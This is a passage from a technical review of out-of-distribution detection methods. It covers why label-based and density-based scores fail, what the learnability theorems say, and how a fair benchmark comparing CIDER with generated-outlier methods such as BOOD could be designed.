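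*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) suggests that this can happen with SupCon. It reports that networks learn to distinguish subclasses early in training but later unlearn the difference. The SupCon loss does not make this inevitable, since some of its solutions preserve subclasses, but the paper conjectures that gradient descent favours simpler solutions that do not.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, analyse classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as X-rays. They divide an input into features that determine its class and independent features that identify its domain. If training keeps only the information needed for the label, the embedding *z* contains no information about the domain features $x_d$:

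$$I(x_d;z)=0$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent. The network learns to tell diseases apart without having to record that the image is an X-ray. Real networks do not compress their inputs this completely, so the theorem describes an extreme case.

Yang and colleagues ran experiments on medical, satellite and agricultural images. On OOD images from other domains, the false positive rate was 38.9% for a network fine-tuned with cross-entropy and 32.9% for a SupCon network with the nearest-neighbour score. Nearest neighbours on frozen DINOv2 features reduced this rate to 0.9%, but had a false positive rate of 79.7% on new classes from the same domain. They therefore use the pretrained features to reject other domains and a supervised network to detect new classes.

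Dropping the labels is not a general solution. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove the reverse of the domain result: a network trained on a task unrelated to the ID labels can discard everything that identifies the classes. In one of their examples, the features of a network trained on faces without labels captured little of the eyebrows and mouth, and the network could not detect unfamiliar facial expressions.

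### Uncertainty about the label

Scores based on the classifier's output are also limited by any features the classifier lacks, and with these scores, uncertainty between known classes can look like evidence that an image is OOD. A photograph of a dog on a sofa is ID if both are known classes, but the network may be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues used such scores to separate ImageNet images that people had given several labels from ImageNet-OOD images, AUROC was only about 60%.

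The opposite error occurs when a network is confident about an OOD image. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. Across 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD sets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

The same pattern appeared in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. FPR95 was about 95% on sentence pairs from image captions. But those pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so accepting them as in-distribution is arguably correct.

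Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how much plausible versions of a network disagree. That disagreement shrinks as the amount of ID data grows, whether or not OOD inputs exist. Li and colleagues tested this by fitting a Bayesian last layer to images of airplanes, dogs and trucks. OOD detection got worse as they added training data. Adding MSP to the Mahalanobis score improved detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on the other two OOD sets.

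### What outliers and scale can repair

Auxiliary outliers supply information that ID data lack, but only about the kinds of outliers they contain. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unseen" class. The network classified bottles and cans as unseen, since they resemble cups, but did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

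OE, which trains the classifier to give outliers equal class probabilities, also reduces accuracy when familiar classes change in appearance. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without OE, using OpenOOD's outliers. OE improved detection on most OOD sets, though not on handwritten digits. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on corrupted CIFAR images, STL-10 and CINIC-10, which all contain different versions of the CIFAR-10 classes.

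STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain ImageNet photographs, as do the training outliers. The network may have learned to give low-confidence predictions on pictures from that source, although this cannot explain the drop in accuracy on corrupted CIFAR images. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured a drop of only about half a point with the same outliers. The size of the drop therefore seems to depend on details of training. The drop still matters to a hospital that wants its classifier to work on images from a new scanner instead of rejecting them all.

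Larger pretrained networks make fewer of these errors but still make them. On ImageNet-OOD, FPR95 with the largest logit as the score was 80.4% for a ResNet-50 and 44.8% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14. In a comparison of 54 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally detected outliers better. Results on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but the OOD images also come from ImageNet-21K, so part of the apparent benefit of pretraining can come from training on the classes that are supposed to be unfamiliar.

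### Why the density of ID data is not enough

Density models do not depend on features chosen for classification, but they face a different difficulty. Let $p(x)$ be the density of ID inputs, $q(x)$ the density of OOD inputs and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are OOD. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input is OOD:

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

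A model can learn the ID density $p$ from ID training data, but that data gives no information about the OOD density $q$. An input that is rare among ID data is probably still ID if it is even rarer among OOD data.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with one-dimensional data. ID values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD values a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio is then

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=e^{2x-2}$$

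so smaller values are always more likely to be ID. The ID density instead favours values close to zero. It ranks 1 as more typical than −2, although at equal shares the odds are even at 1 and about 400 to 1 in favour of ID at −2.

Suppose a detector uses the density of a Gaussian with variance 1 and an adjustable mean $\mu$. The table gives its AUROC for this example and for a second one in which the OOD values centre on −2.

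| Mean of the model | OOD mean 2 | OOD mean −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact ID density) | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| −1 | 91.9 | 50.0 |
| Approaching −∞ | 92.1 | 7.9 |

Moving the model away from the ID data improves detection in the first case and ruins it in the second. The ID data are the same in both cases, so they give no basis for choosing a model.

The ID density would rank inputs correctly if OOD inputs were spread evenly, because $q$ would then be constant. But whether they are spread evenly depends on how the data is represented. Replacing each value in the example with the share of ID data below it spreads the ID values evenly between 0 and 1. Their density is then the same everywhere, so it cannot rank inputs, while the ratio $q/p$ for each input is unchanged.

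Typicality tests involve a similar choice about which statistic to measure. For a standard Gaussian in many dimensions, a vector of zeros has an unusual length but a typical coordinate average, while a vector of ones has a typical length but an unusual average.

Three experiments show that a better density model need not be a better detector:

- Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to ResNet-50 features, as the Mahalanobis score does. Replacing the fitted covariance gradually with the identity matrix made the model fit ID data worse, but steadily improved detection of ImageNet-OOD.
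- They trained flows of several sizes on photographs of celebrities and used CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The worst-fitting models detected poorly, but beyond a certain point AUROC fell as the fit improved.
- A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

The last two experiments used uncorrected likelihoods or losses, so they are not evidence against likelihood ratios. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that such ratios are the principled score, not just a correction. Each likelihood ratio needs a stand-in for the OOD distribution $q$, such as a model of the background or an image compressor. OE uses real outliers as the stand-in, and synthesis methods use artificial ones. All these methods can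 fail when later OOD inputs differ from the stand-in.

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that estimate too requires an assumption about $q$.

### What the learnability theorems rule out

Li and colleagues do not regard OOD detection as fundamentally difficult, since a dog is plainly different from a truck. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, prove that no algorithm can solve some versions of the problem. The algorithm receives only ID training data and produces a rule *h* that either assigns an ID class or flags an input as OOD. If a share $\alpha$ of test inputs is OOD, the rule's expected loss is

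$$R^\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Detection is learnable if this loss approaches the lowest achievable value as the training set grows, at a common rate for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

The training data reveal nothing about $\alpha$, so the same rule has to work for every value. For a single pair of distributions, Fang and colleagues show that this is possible exactly when

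$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where inf denotes the lowest value that the permitted rules can approach. In other words, avoiding ID errors must not conflict with avoiding OOD errors.

Overlap creates such a conflict. Suppose ID values are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and OOD values from 1 to 3. Accepting everything up to 2 avoids all ID errors, and rejecting everything from 1 upwards avoids all OOD errors, so the right-hand side is zero. But no single rule can do both. If half the inputs are OOD, even the best rule is wrong 25% of the time. The best rule accepts values between 1 and 2 if OOD inputs are rare and rejects them if OOD inputs are common, but ID data contain no information about which case applies. Detection is therefore not learnable if every pair of distributions is allowed.

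Detection can fail even when in-distribution and OOD data do not overlap, because OOD inputs might occupy gaps left by a finite training set. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable for a class of rules that has limited complexity, can flag any given input as OOD and includes rules that accept infinitely many inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so ranking inputs instead of choosing a threshold does not avoid the problem.

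These theorems concern guarantees for whole families of distributions, so they do not imply that a detector must fail on a particular test set such as CIFAR-100.

### Which assumptions make detection possible

Fang and colleagues also identify conditions that restore learnability, such as a finite number of possible inputs combined with no overlap and a large enough network. The number of possible digital images is finite, but a CIFAR image can take $256^{3072}$ different values, so the guarantee has little relevance to realistic training sets.

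Another result shows that when there are finitely many possible ID distributions, detection is learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest ID error and the lowest OOD error across all the OOD distributions that can be paired with that ID distribution. A third result shows that detection is also learnable if a perfect rule exists, the combined density of ID and OOD data is neither extremely high nor extremely low anywhere it is positive, and the size of the input space and the complexity of the rules are subject to some limits.

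The most relevant assumption for distance-based methods is a gap of more than a distance $\tau$ between the region of ID data and any OOD input. Fang and colleagues show that, with such a gap, nearest-neighbour detection approaches the best possible result, provided the input space is closed and bounded and the ID classes are themselves learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes a general procedure that accepts only inputs that no permitted OOD distribution could produce. When $\tau$ is known, the procedure accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of at least one training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as the training data fill the ID region.

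Garov and Chaudhuri also let the amount of training data depend on the distribution, a weaker requirement than a common rate. Even then, the absence of overlap is not sufficient by itself, but it becomes sufficient if either the ID or the OOD density is smooth, with a known limit on how abruptly it can change. If the ID region also has a known maximum size, there is a common limit on the required data.

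A distance-based detector needs the gap between ID and OOD data to exist in the space where it measures distance. Cats and dogs look different in photographs, but the three-class network placed them at almost the same position in that space. CIDER widens the gaps between ID classes, but the theorem requires a gap between ID and OOD data. Far-OOD data, which differ clearly from ID data in content and style, fit this assumption best. Near-OOD data may overlap with ID data, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detecting them is feasible.

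## What would a fair comparison with generated outliers require?

On CIFAR-100, Ming and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 46.89% for CIDER. Liao and colleagues reported 10.67% for BOOD, which trains on images generated just past the classifier's decision boundaries, and 40.31% for Dream-OOD, the best earlier method in their table. The CIDER figure comes from a separate experiment, and Liao and colleagues did not test CIDER, so these results are not enough to conclude that CIDER cannot compete with generated images.

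### What the published tables compare

The main comparisons for NPOS and GOOD also leave out CIDER. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes it alongside VOS, NPOS and TagFog, which trains on artificial outlier images. The table lists the conditions behind each set of results.

| Source | Generative methods | Network | OOD test sets | Training length | Tuning | CIDER's results |
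|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues | None | ResNet-34 | House numbers, textures, Places365, LSUN, iSUN | 500 epochs | Prototype update factor chosen on the test sets | Own run |
| Tao and colleagues | VOS, NPOS | CLIP, last two blocks trained | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, textures | 20 epochs | Settings compared on the test sets | None |
| Liao and colleagues | VOS, NPOS, Dream-OOD, BOOD | ResNet-34 | As for CIDER | Not stated | No validation outliers named | None |
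| Gao and colleagues | Dream-OOD, FodFoM, GOOD | ResNet-34 | As for CIDER, with shrunken LSUN images | 200 epochs of fine-tuning | Weight of the outlier loss chosen on the test sets | None |
| Ye and colleagues | VOS, NPOS, TagFog | ResNet-34 | As for CIDER, with two versions of LSUN | Not stated for earlier methods | Settings compared on the test sets | Five of six copied |

The second row describes a test on 100 ImageNet classes, and the others describe tests on CIFAR-100. Gao and colleagues also compared GOOD with NCIS and BOOD, but only on ImageNet-100.

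Ye and colleagues do not say whether they retrained CIDER, but five of their six CIFAR-100 CIDER results match Ming and colleagues' figures to two decimal places. Copying is also common among the generative papers. Fourteen rows in Gao and colleagues' ImageNet-100 table have the same averages as rows in Liao and colleagues' table, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence about Dream-OOD or NPOS.

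Copying a baseline's published figures avoids the risk of retraining it badly, but the figures still reflect the conditions of the original experiment. On ImageNet-100, with OOD images from the same four sources, CIDER's published FPR95 is below 8% in Ming and colleagues' study, 37.5% in Peng and colleagues' and 48.0% in Ye and colleagues'. For NPOS it is 5.8% with CLIP, 36.1% with a ResNet-50 and 44.0% with a ResNet-34. Depending on which tables are compared, either method's FPR95 can be less than a fifth of the other's.

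### One test set in two versions

Researchers either crop or shrink LSUN's photographs of scenes to match CIFAR's image size. In Ye and colleagues' table, CIDER has an FPR95 of 16.2% on the cropped version and 69.5% on the shrunken one. Replacing one version with the other therefore changes CIDER's average over five test sets by almost 11 points (53.3 / 5).

| Version of LSUN | CIDER | NPOS | Lead of NPOS |
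|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped | 46.89 | 45.33 | 1.56 |
| Shrunken | 57.55 | 46.49 | 11.06 |

CIDER's well-known 46.89% uses the cropped version of LSUN. Liao and colleagues write only "LSUN", but Gao and colleagues reprint the same Dream-OOD result under the name of the resized version. If Gao and colleagues are right, BOOD's 10.67% should be compared with a CIDER figure of about 57.6%, which is a wider gap than with 46.89%.

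The network does not explain the gap either. Both studies used a ResNet-34, and BOOD's FPR95 was almost the same with a ResNet-18 (10.8%) and a ResNet-50 (11.2%). Liao and colleagues' test sets were not much easier overall, since the MSP baseline had an FPR95 of 80.2% in their study and 83.1% in Ming and colleagues'.

iSUN accounts for about two-fifths of the gap. BOOD's FPR95 there is 0.2%, compared with 71.7% for CIDER, and this is the test set where a classifier may recognise traces of shrinking. Without iSUN, BOOD still leads by 13.3% to 40.7%. BOOD's advantage may well be real, but the published figures cannot show whether it comes from the way BOOD chooses its outliers or from something else that CIDER did not have.

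A fair comparison requires retraining every method, preparing all images with the same cropping or shrinking procedure, and reporting results on each test set separately.

### What the generator has already seen

CIDER learned only from the 50,000 labelled images in CIFAR-100. BOOD also used Stable Diffusion and CLIP's text encoder, whose web training data probably include many of the test classes. The generator can therefore produce outliers from those classes for the classifier to train on, even if nobody meant to include them.

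An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how this could happen. They trained a classifier on five CIFAR-10 classes and steered a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 away from those classes. In a plot of the features, the steered images moved towards the five classes the classifier had not seen. They take this as a sign that the steering is meaningful, but the diffusion model had presumably learned all ten classes, so it could produce the missing five when pushed away from the others.

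Pretraining on web images can also improve OOD detection without any outliers, and such outside data can matter more than the choice of detector. Tao and colleagues tested CLIP on ImageNet-100 without further training, comparing each image with the names of the 100 classes, and its average FPR95 was 24.7%. BOOD's ResNet-34, trained on the ID images and 100,000 generated ones, had an FPR95 of 35.4% on OOD images from the same sources, though the two studies may have used different sets of 100 classes.

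A fair comparison could make the data comparable in two ways. In a closed test, the generator would train only on the ID images that CIDER also receives, which would show whether generation itself adds anything. BOOD and Dream-OOD could not run unchanged in this test, because they need a model that turns text embeddings into images, but GOOD's steering works with any diffusion model. In an open test, every method could use the web data, and CIDER would start from an encoder pretrained on the same collection as the generator. An engineer who is free to use any public model would care more about this test.

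### Two controls for the generated images

If generated outliers perform best in the open test, the benefit could come from generating new images or simply from access to the web collection that trained the generator. To separate the two, a researcher can retrieve real images from that collection and use them as auxiliary outliers. For each generated image, the researcher would pick the real image with the most similar embedding, then remove any retrieved images that show ID classes. If the retrieved images work equally well, ordinary outlier exposure is enough.

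The second control concerns how a method chooses its outliers. Liao and colleagues ran a version of this control by changing the embeddings in three ways before Stable Diffusion turned them into images. The table shows average results on CIFAR-100.

| Change to the embeddings | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the class centre | 40.51 | 91.63 |
| Random Gaussian noise | 18.99 | 95.04 |
| Across the decision boundary (BOOD) | 10.67 | 97.42 |

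Adding random noise to embeddings gives an FPR95 21 points lower than Dream-OOD's 40.31%, which is more than two-thirds of BOOD's lead. Most of that lead therefore does not depend on crossing a decision boundary, and may come from differences in training or the choice of starting embeddings. Liao and colleagues do not say how large the noise was, or whether it was added to embeddings near the boundary or to randomly chosen ones. A stricter control would start from the same embeddings as BOOD and move each one the same distance in a random direction.

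Ye and colleagues' own method offers a cheap reference point, because it needs neither a generator nor outside images. A convolutional network computes a feature vector for each region of an image before averaging them. The method selects the regions for which the classifier gives the correct class a very low probability, below 1% on CIFAR-100. These usually show background, such as the branches around a bird. Fine-tuning then shortens their feature vectors with the loss

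$$L=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\max(\lVert z_i\rVert-\mu,\,0)$$

where $S$ is the set of selected regions, $z_i$ is the feature vector of region *i* and $\mu$ is a target length, 2 on CIFAR-100. A vector of length 5 adds 3 to the sum, and one of length 1.5 adds nothing. After 30 epochs of fine-tuning, average FPR95 over six test sets was 34.8%, compared with 45.8% for NPOS and 50.7% for CIDER. The CIDER figure is mostly copied, so this is not a fair comparison with CIDER. But an image generator that takes hours to run should at least beat outliers cut from the training images themselves.

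The ID test images should also include ordinary generated images of the ID classes, because a detector that flags them is reacting to traces of the generator.

### Changing the training and the score separately

CIDER usually scores an image by its distance to the nearest training images, while BOOD uses an energy-based score. Comparing only the finished detectors therefore doesn't separate the effects of training from those of scoring.

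The choice of score alone can make a large difference, as GOOD's combined score did on ImageNet-100. When Ye and colleagues applied five scores to their CIFAR-100 network, FPR95 ranged from 34.6% with ODIN to 48.4% with MSP. ODIN is a softmax score that uses a temperature and a small change to the input.

A fair experiment would therefore apply the same scores to every network. Energy, nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis++ would cover the main types. All three can score one image at a time, so a detector in use could compute them. Gao and colleagues' combined score would not qualify unless they fixed its weight in advance, because that weight depends on the whole test set.

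A fair comparison also needs to vary the classification loss and the outliers separately, because methods can combine them. NPOS already uses CIDER's compactness loss. In Tao and colleagues' experiments, replacing cross-entropy with that loss in VOS lowered its FPR95 from 19.2% to 15.1%, with outliers made the same way. A comparison can therefore train one model with cross-entropy and another with CIDER's loss, then add the same outliers to both. This also shows whether generated outliers still help once CIDER has shaped the embeddings.

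### Networks, epochs and computing time

Every method should run on at least two types of network, with the same starting weights for all methods on each, because the ranking can change with the network. In Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, CIDER's FPR95 is 7.3 points lower than SSD+'s with a ResNet-34 but 6.2 points higher with a wider network.

Matching the number of epochs is not sufficient either, because generative methods also do a lot of work outside classifier training. These are some published times:

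- BOOD took about 16.7 hours, with 8.5 for training the final classifier and most of the rest for generating images.
- Dream-OOD took 26.8 hours on ImageNet-100, if one adds up the stages that Gao and colleagues list: 8.2 for learning the embeddings, 10.1 for generation and 8.5 for training.
- NCIS needed up to 13 hours on eight graphics processors just to extract embeddings.
- CIDER took about 18 hours for 500 epochs on CIFAR-100, according to Zou and colleagues' timing.

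These studies used different hardware, so their training times are only roughly comparable. The times suggest that CIDER does not take much less time to train than BOOD. If the hardware were equal, CIDER could train for about 200 more epochs in the 7.5 hours that BOOD takes to generate images.

GOOD needs fewer images than BOOD, but each takes longer to generate. Gao and colleagues report that steering makes generation take 5.7 times as long, so their 23,000 images take as long to generate as 131,000 unsteered ones, about 30% more than BOOD's 100,000. GOOD saves time because it doesn't have to learn or sample embeddings first.

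The fairest comparison would give each method the same total computing time, including generation, preparation and tuning. The one-off training of Stable Diffusion or a pretrained encoder would not count towards this total because many projects share these models, but the comparison should list the pretrained models each method used.

### Tuning without OOD data

Several of the published results depend on settings that researchers chose using the OOD test sets. OpenOOD avoids this by using separate validation outliers, but the results then depend on which outliers it uses. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that the choice of tuning images can even change the ranking of detectors.

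Their alternative uses only the ID training set. They leave out some classes at random, train a network on the others and treat the missing classes as OOD. After repeating this with different missing classes, they choose the detector settings with the best average AUROC. They then apply those settings to the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

They compared this with two simpler sources of tuning images: random noise, and ID images with small adversarial changes that increase the classifier's loss. The table shows near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 for a nearest-neighbour detector with one setting and for PLF, which reshapes the features using a function with seven settings.

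| Tuning images | Nearest neighbours | PLF |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 79.6 | 69.1 |
| Adversarial changes | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| Held-out ID classes | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| OpenOOD's validation outliers | 80.2 | 80.8 |

Tuning on noise lowered PLF's score by about 12 points, probably because its seven settings let it adapt to peculiarities of noise that real images do not share. Nearest neighbours has much less room to adapt in this way, but tuning on noise can still hurt it. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, its near-OOD AUROC was 60.1% when tuned on noise and 71.5% when tuned on held-out classes.

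Tuning on held-out classes works better for near-OOD than for far-OOD data. Mondal and colleagues compared it with OpenOOD's tuning for five detectors on both ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. Held-out classes gave a higher near-OOD AUROC in eight of the ten comparisons but a lower far-OOD AUROC in all ten. One reason may be that the held-out ImageNet classes look much like the remaining ones. Another may be that OpenOOD's validation images for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the far-OOD test sets.

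The method was designed for post-hoc detectors, but it could also be used to choose CIDER's prototype update factor or the number of steps that BOOD takes past the boundary. This would take much more computation, since each setting needs new training. For CIFAR-100, Mondal and colleagues trained 80 networks, using eight different numbers of missing classes and ten random choices of classes for each number. Training that many networks with CIDER would take about two months on one machine for a single setting. One number of missing classes and a few random choices may be enough, since in their ImageNet-200 results the number of missing classes changed average AUROC by less than one point.

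In the open test, if researchers leave leopards out of the detector's training data, Stable Diffusion can still generate leopards and may produce one as an outlier. Settings chosen this way would then favour generated images that show the missing classes. In the closed test, researchers would also have to retrain the generator without those classes.

### Training outliers from a different group

Training and test outliers can still resemble each other after shared classes are removed. Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026), in *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply a stricter rule to time series such as heartbeats, sound and motion-sensor readings. They use each of 158 datasets in turn as the ID data. Other datasets with the same type of signal count as near-OOD, and those with a different type count as far-OOD. A network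 tested on near-OOD data can use only far-OOD outliers in training, and vice versa.

The HyperTF method has one encoder for the signal over time and another for its frequencies, and trains both to place signals near prototypes on a sphere. Training can also include auxiliary outliers through a contrastive loss, which pulls together two altered copies of the same outlier and pushes them away from other outliers and ID signals, so the outliers do not have to form one group. The table gives average FPR95 with Mahalanobis++ for single-channel and multichannel datasets.

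| Training | One channel, near | One channel, far | Several channels, near | Several channels, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 12.91 | 2.12 | 6.05 | 3.30 |
| Outliers from the other group | 12.56 | 1.90 | 4.94 | 4.21 |
| Same, blended with ID signals | 12.54 | 1.92 | 4.88 | 3.03 |

Under this rule, outliers still helped in most cases, but only by about a point or less, and without blending they made one result worse. These gains are much smaller than those of outlier exposure on CIFAR, but the baselines were already strong and left little room for improvement. The far-OOD tests used fewer and less varied training outliers than the near-OOD tests, so the two directions are not directly comparable. A version for images should use equal numbers of outliers.

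On near-OOD data, the MSP score did worse with outlier exposure than without it. Its FPR95 was 72.6% compared with 67.0% for one channel, and 76.1% compared with 62.5% for several. But MSP was close to chance on these data even without outliers, so it is a poor basis for judging whether outliers can help.

The benchmark also includes CIDER, with the same type of encoder and embedding size as the other methods. CIDER had a higher near-OOD FPR95 than SSD+ with Mahalanobis++ (15.4% vs. 12.9% with one channel, and 13.8% vs. 10.0% with several). In a separate ablation, adding CIDER's dispersion loss to an early version of HyperTF raised near-OOD FPR95 from 10.2% to 12.5% with nearest neighbours and barely changed the far-OOD result. This is only a partial test of CIDER, because HyperTF learns its prototypes by gradient descent, while CIDER computes them as moving averages of the embeddings.

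For images, researchers could sort the test sets into scenes, textures, digits, and plants and animals. Before testing on scenes, they would remove scenes from both the retrieved and the generated outliers. A pretrained classifier could sort the images, with people checking a sample. If a method's lead disappears after this removal, its outliers were useful mainly because they resembled the test images.

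### How many runs are enough?

In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-200 test, CIDER had a near-OOD AUROC of 80.58% with a standard deviation of 1.75 over three runs. NPOS had 79.40% with a standard deviation of 0.39. The difference is 1.18 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.75^2}{3}+\frac{0.39^2}{3}}\approx 1.04$$

CIDER's lead is therefore only about 1.1 standard errors, which is too small to show which method is better. With three runs per method, the standard deviations are so uncertain that a lead would need to be about four standard errors, or four points, to pass the usual 5% test.

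If the true difference were 1.18 points and the standard deviations stayed the same, about 20 runs of each method would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Ten runs of each would reliably detect a difference of about 1.8 points. CIDER contributes 95% of the squared standard error, so extra runs of CIDER would help far more than extra runs of NPOS.

BOOD's lead on CIFAR-100 is much larger than this variation, so repeating the original experiments would not show what causes it. Repeated runs would be important for the controls, where the differences could be small.

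### A complete design

The first table gives the conditions that would apply to every method.

| Part of the experiment | Specification |
|---|---|
| ID data | CIFAR-100 for the full experiment, then ImageNet-200 for the main comparisons |
| Network | ResNet-34, with a vision transformer as a second network for the main comparisons |
| Classification loss | Cross-entropy or CIDER's loss |
| Outliers | None, generated images aimed at the edge of the ID data, generated images with random changes of the same size, or retrieved real images |
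| Outlier loss | The same yes-or-no loss on the encoder's features, with equal numbers of outliers |
| Closed test | Generator and classifier train only on ID images, with no retrieved images |
| Open test | All classifiers start from the same encoder, pretrained on the generator's web collection |
| Detection scores | Energy, nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis++ for every network |
| Computing time | Equal totals, including generation and tuning |
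| Tuning | Held-out ID classes, with the same number of attempts for each method |
| Test data | Near-OOD and far-OOD sets prepared in the same way, with related groups removed from the training outliers |
| Runs | At least ten per condition, with more for methods whose results vary most |
| Results | AUROC, FPR95 and ID accuracy, with separate OOD results for each test set |

The open test has eight combinations of loss and outliers, and the closed test has six. With ten runs of each, the full CIFAR-100 experiment would need 140 training runs. At 17 hours per run, that is about 2,400 hours, or 12 days on eight GPUs, not counting the second network or ImageNet-200.

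The second table lists the possible results and the approach that each would favour.

| Comparison | Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER without outliers against cross-entropy with aimed generated images, closed test | CIDER is ahead | Shaping the embeddings, when only ID data are available |
| The same comparison | Generated images are ahead | Generating outliers, even without outside data |
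| The same comparison in both tests | Generated images are ahead only in the open test | Using outside data, through either generation or retrieval |
| Aimed generated images against retrieved real images | Retrieved images do at least as well | Ordinary outlier exposure |
| Aimed generated images against random changes | Both do equally well | A simpler generator that does not search for the edge of the ID data |
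| CIDER with generated images against each one alone | The combination is ahead of both | Using the two approaches together |
| The same networks with three scores | A method leads with only one score | That pairing of training and score, not the training method in general |
| Ordinary generated pictures of ID classes | The detector flags many of them | Neither approach, until the generated images no longer carry recognisable traces |
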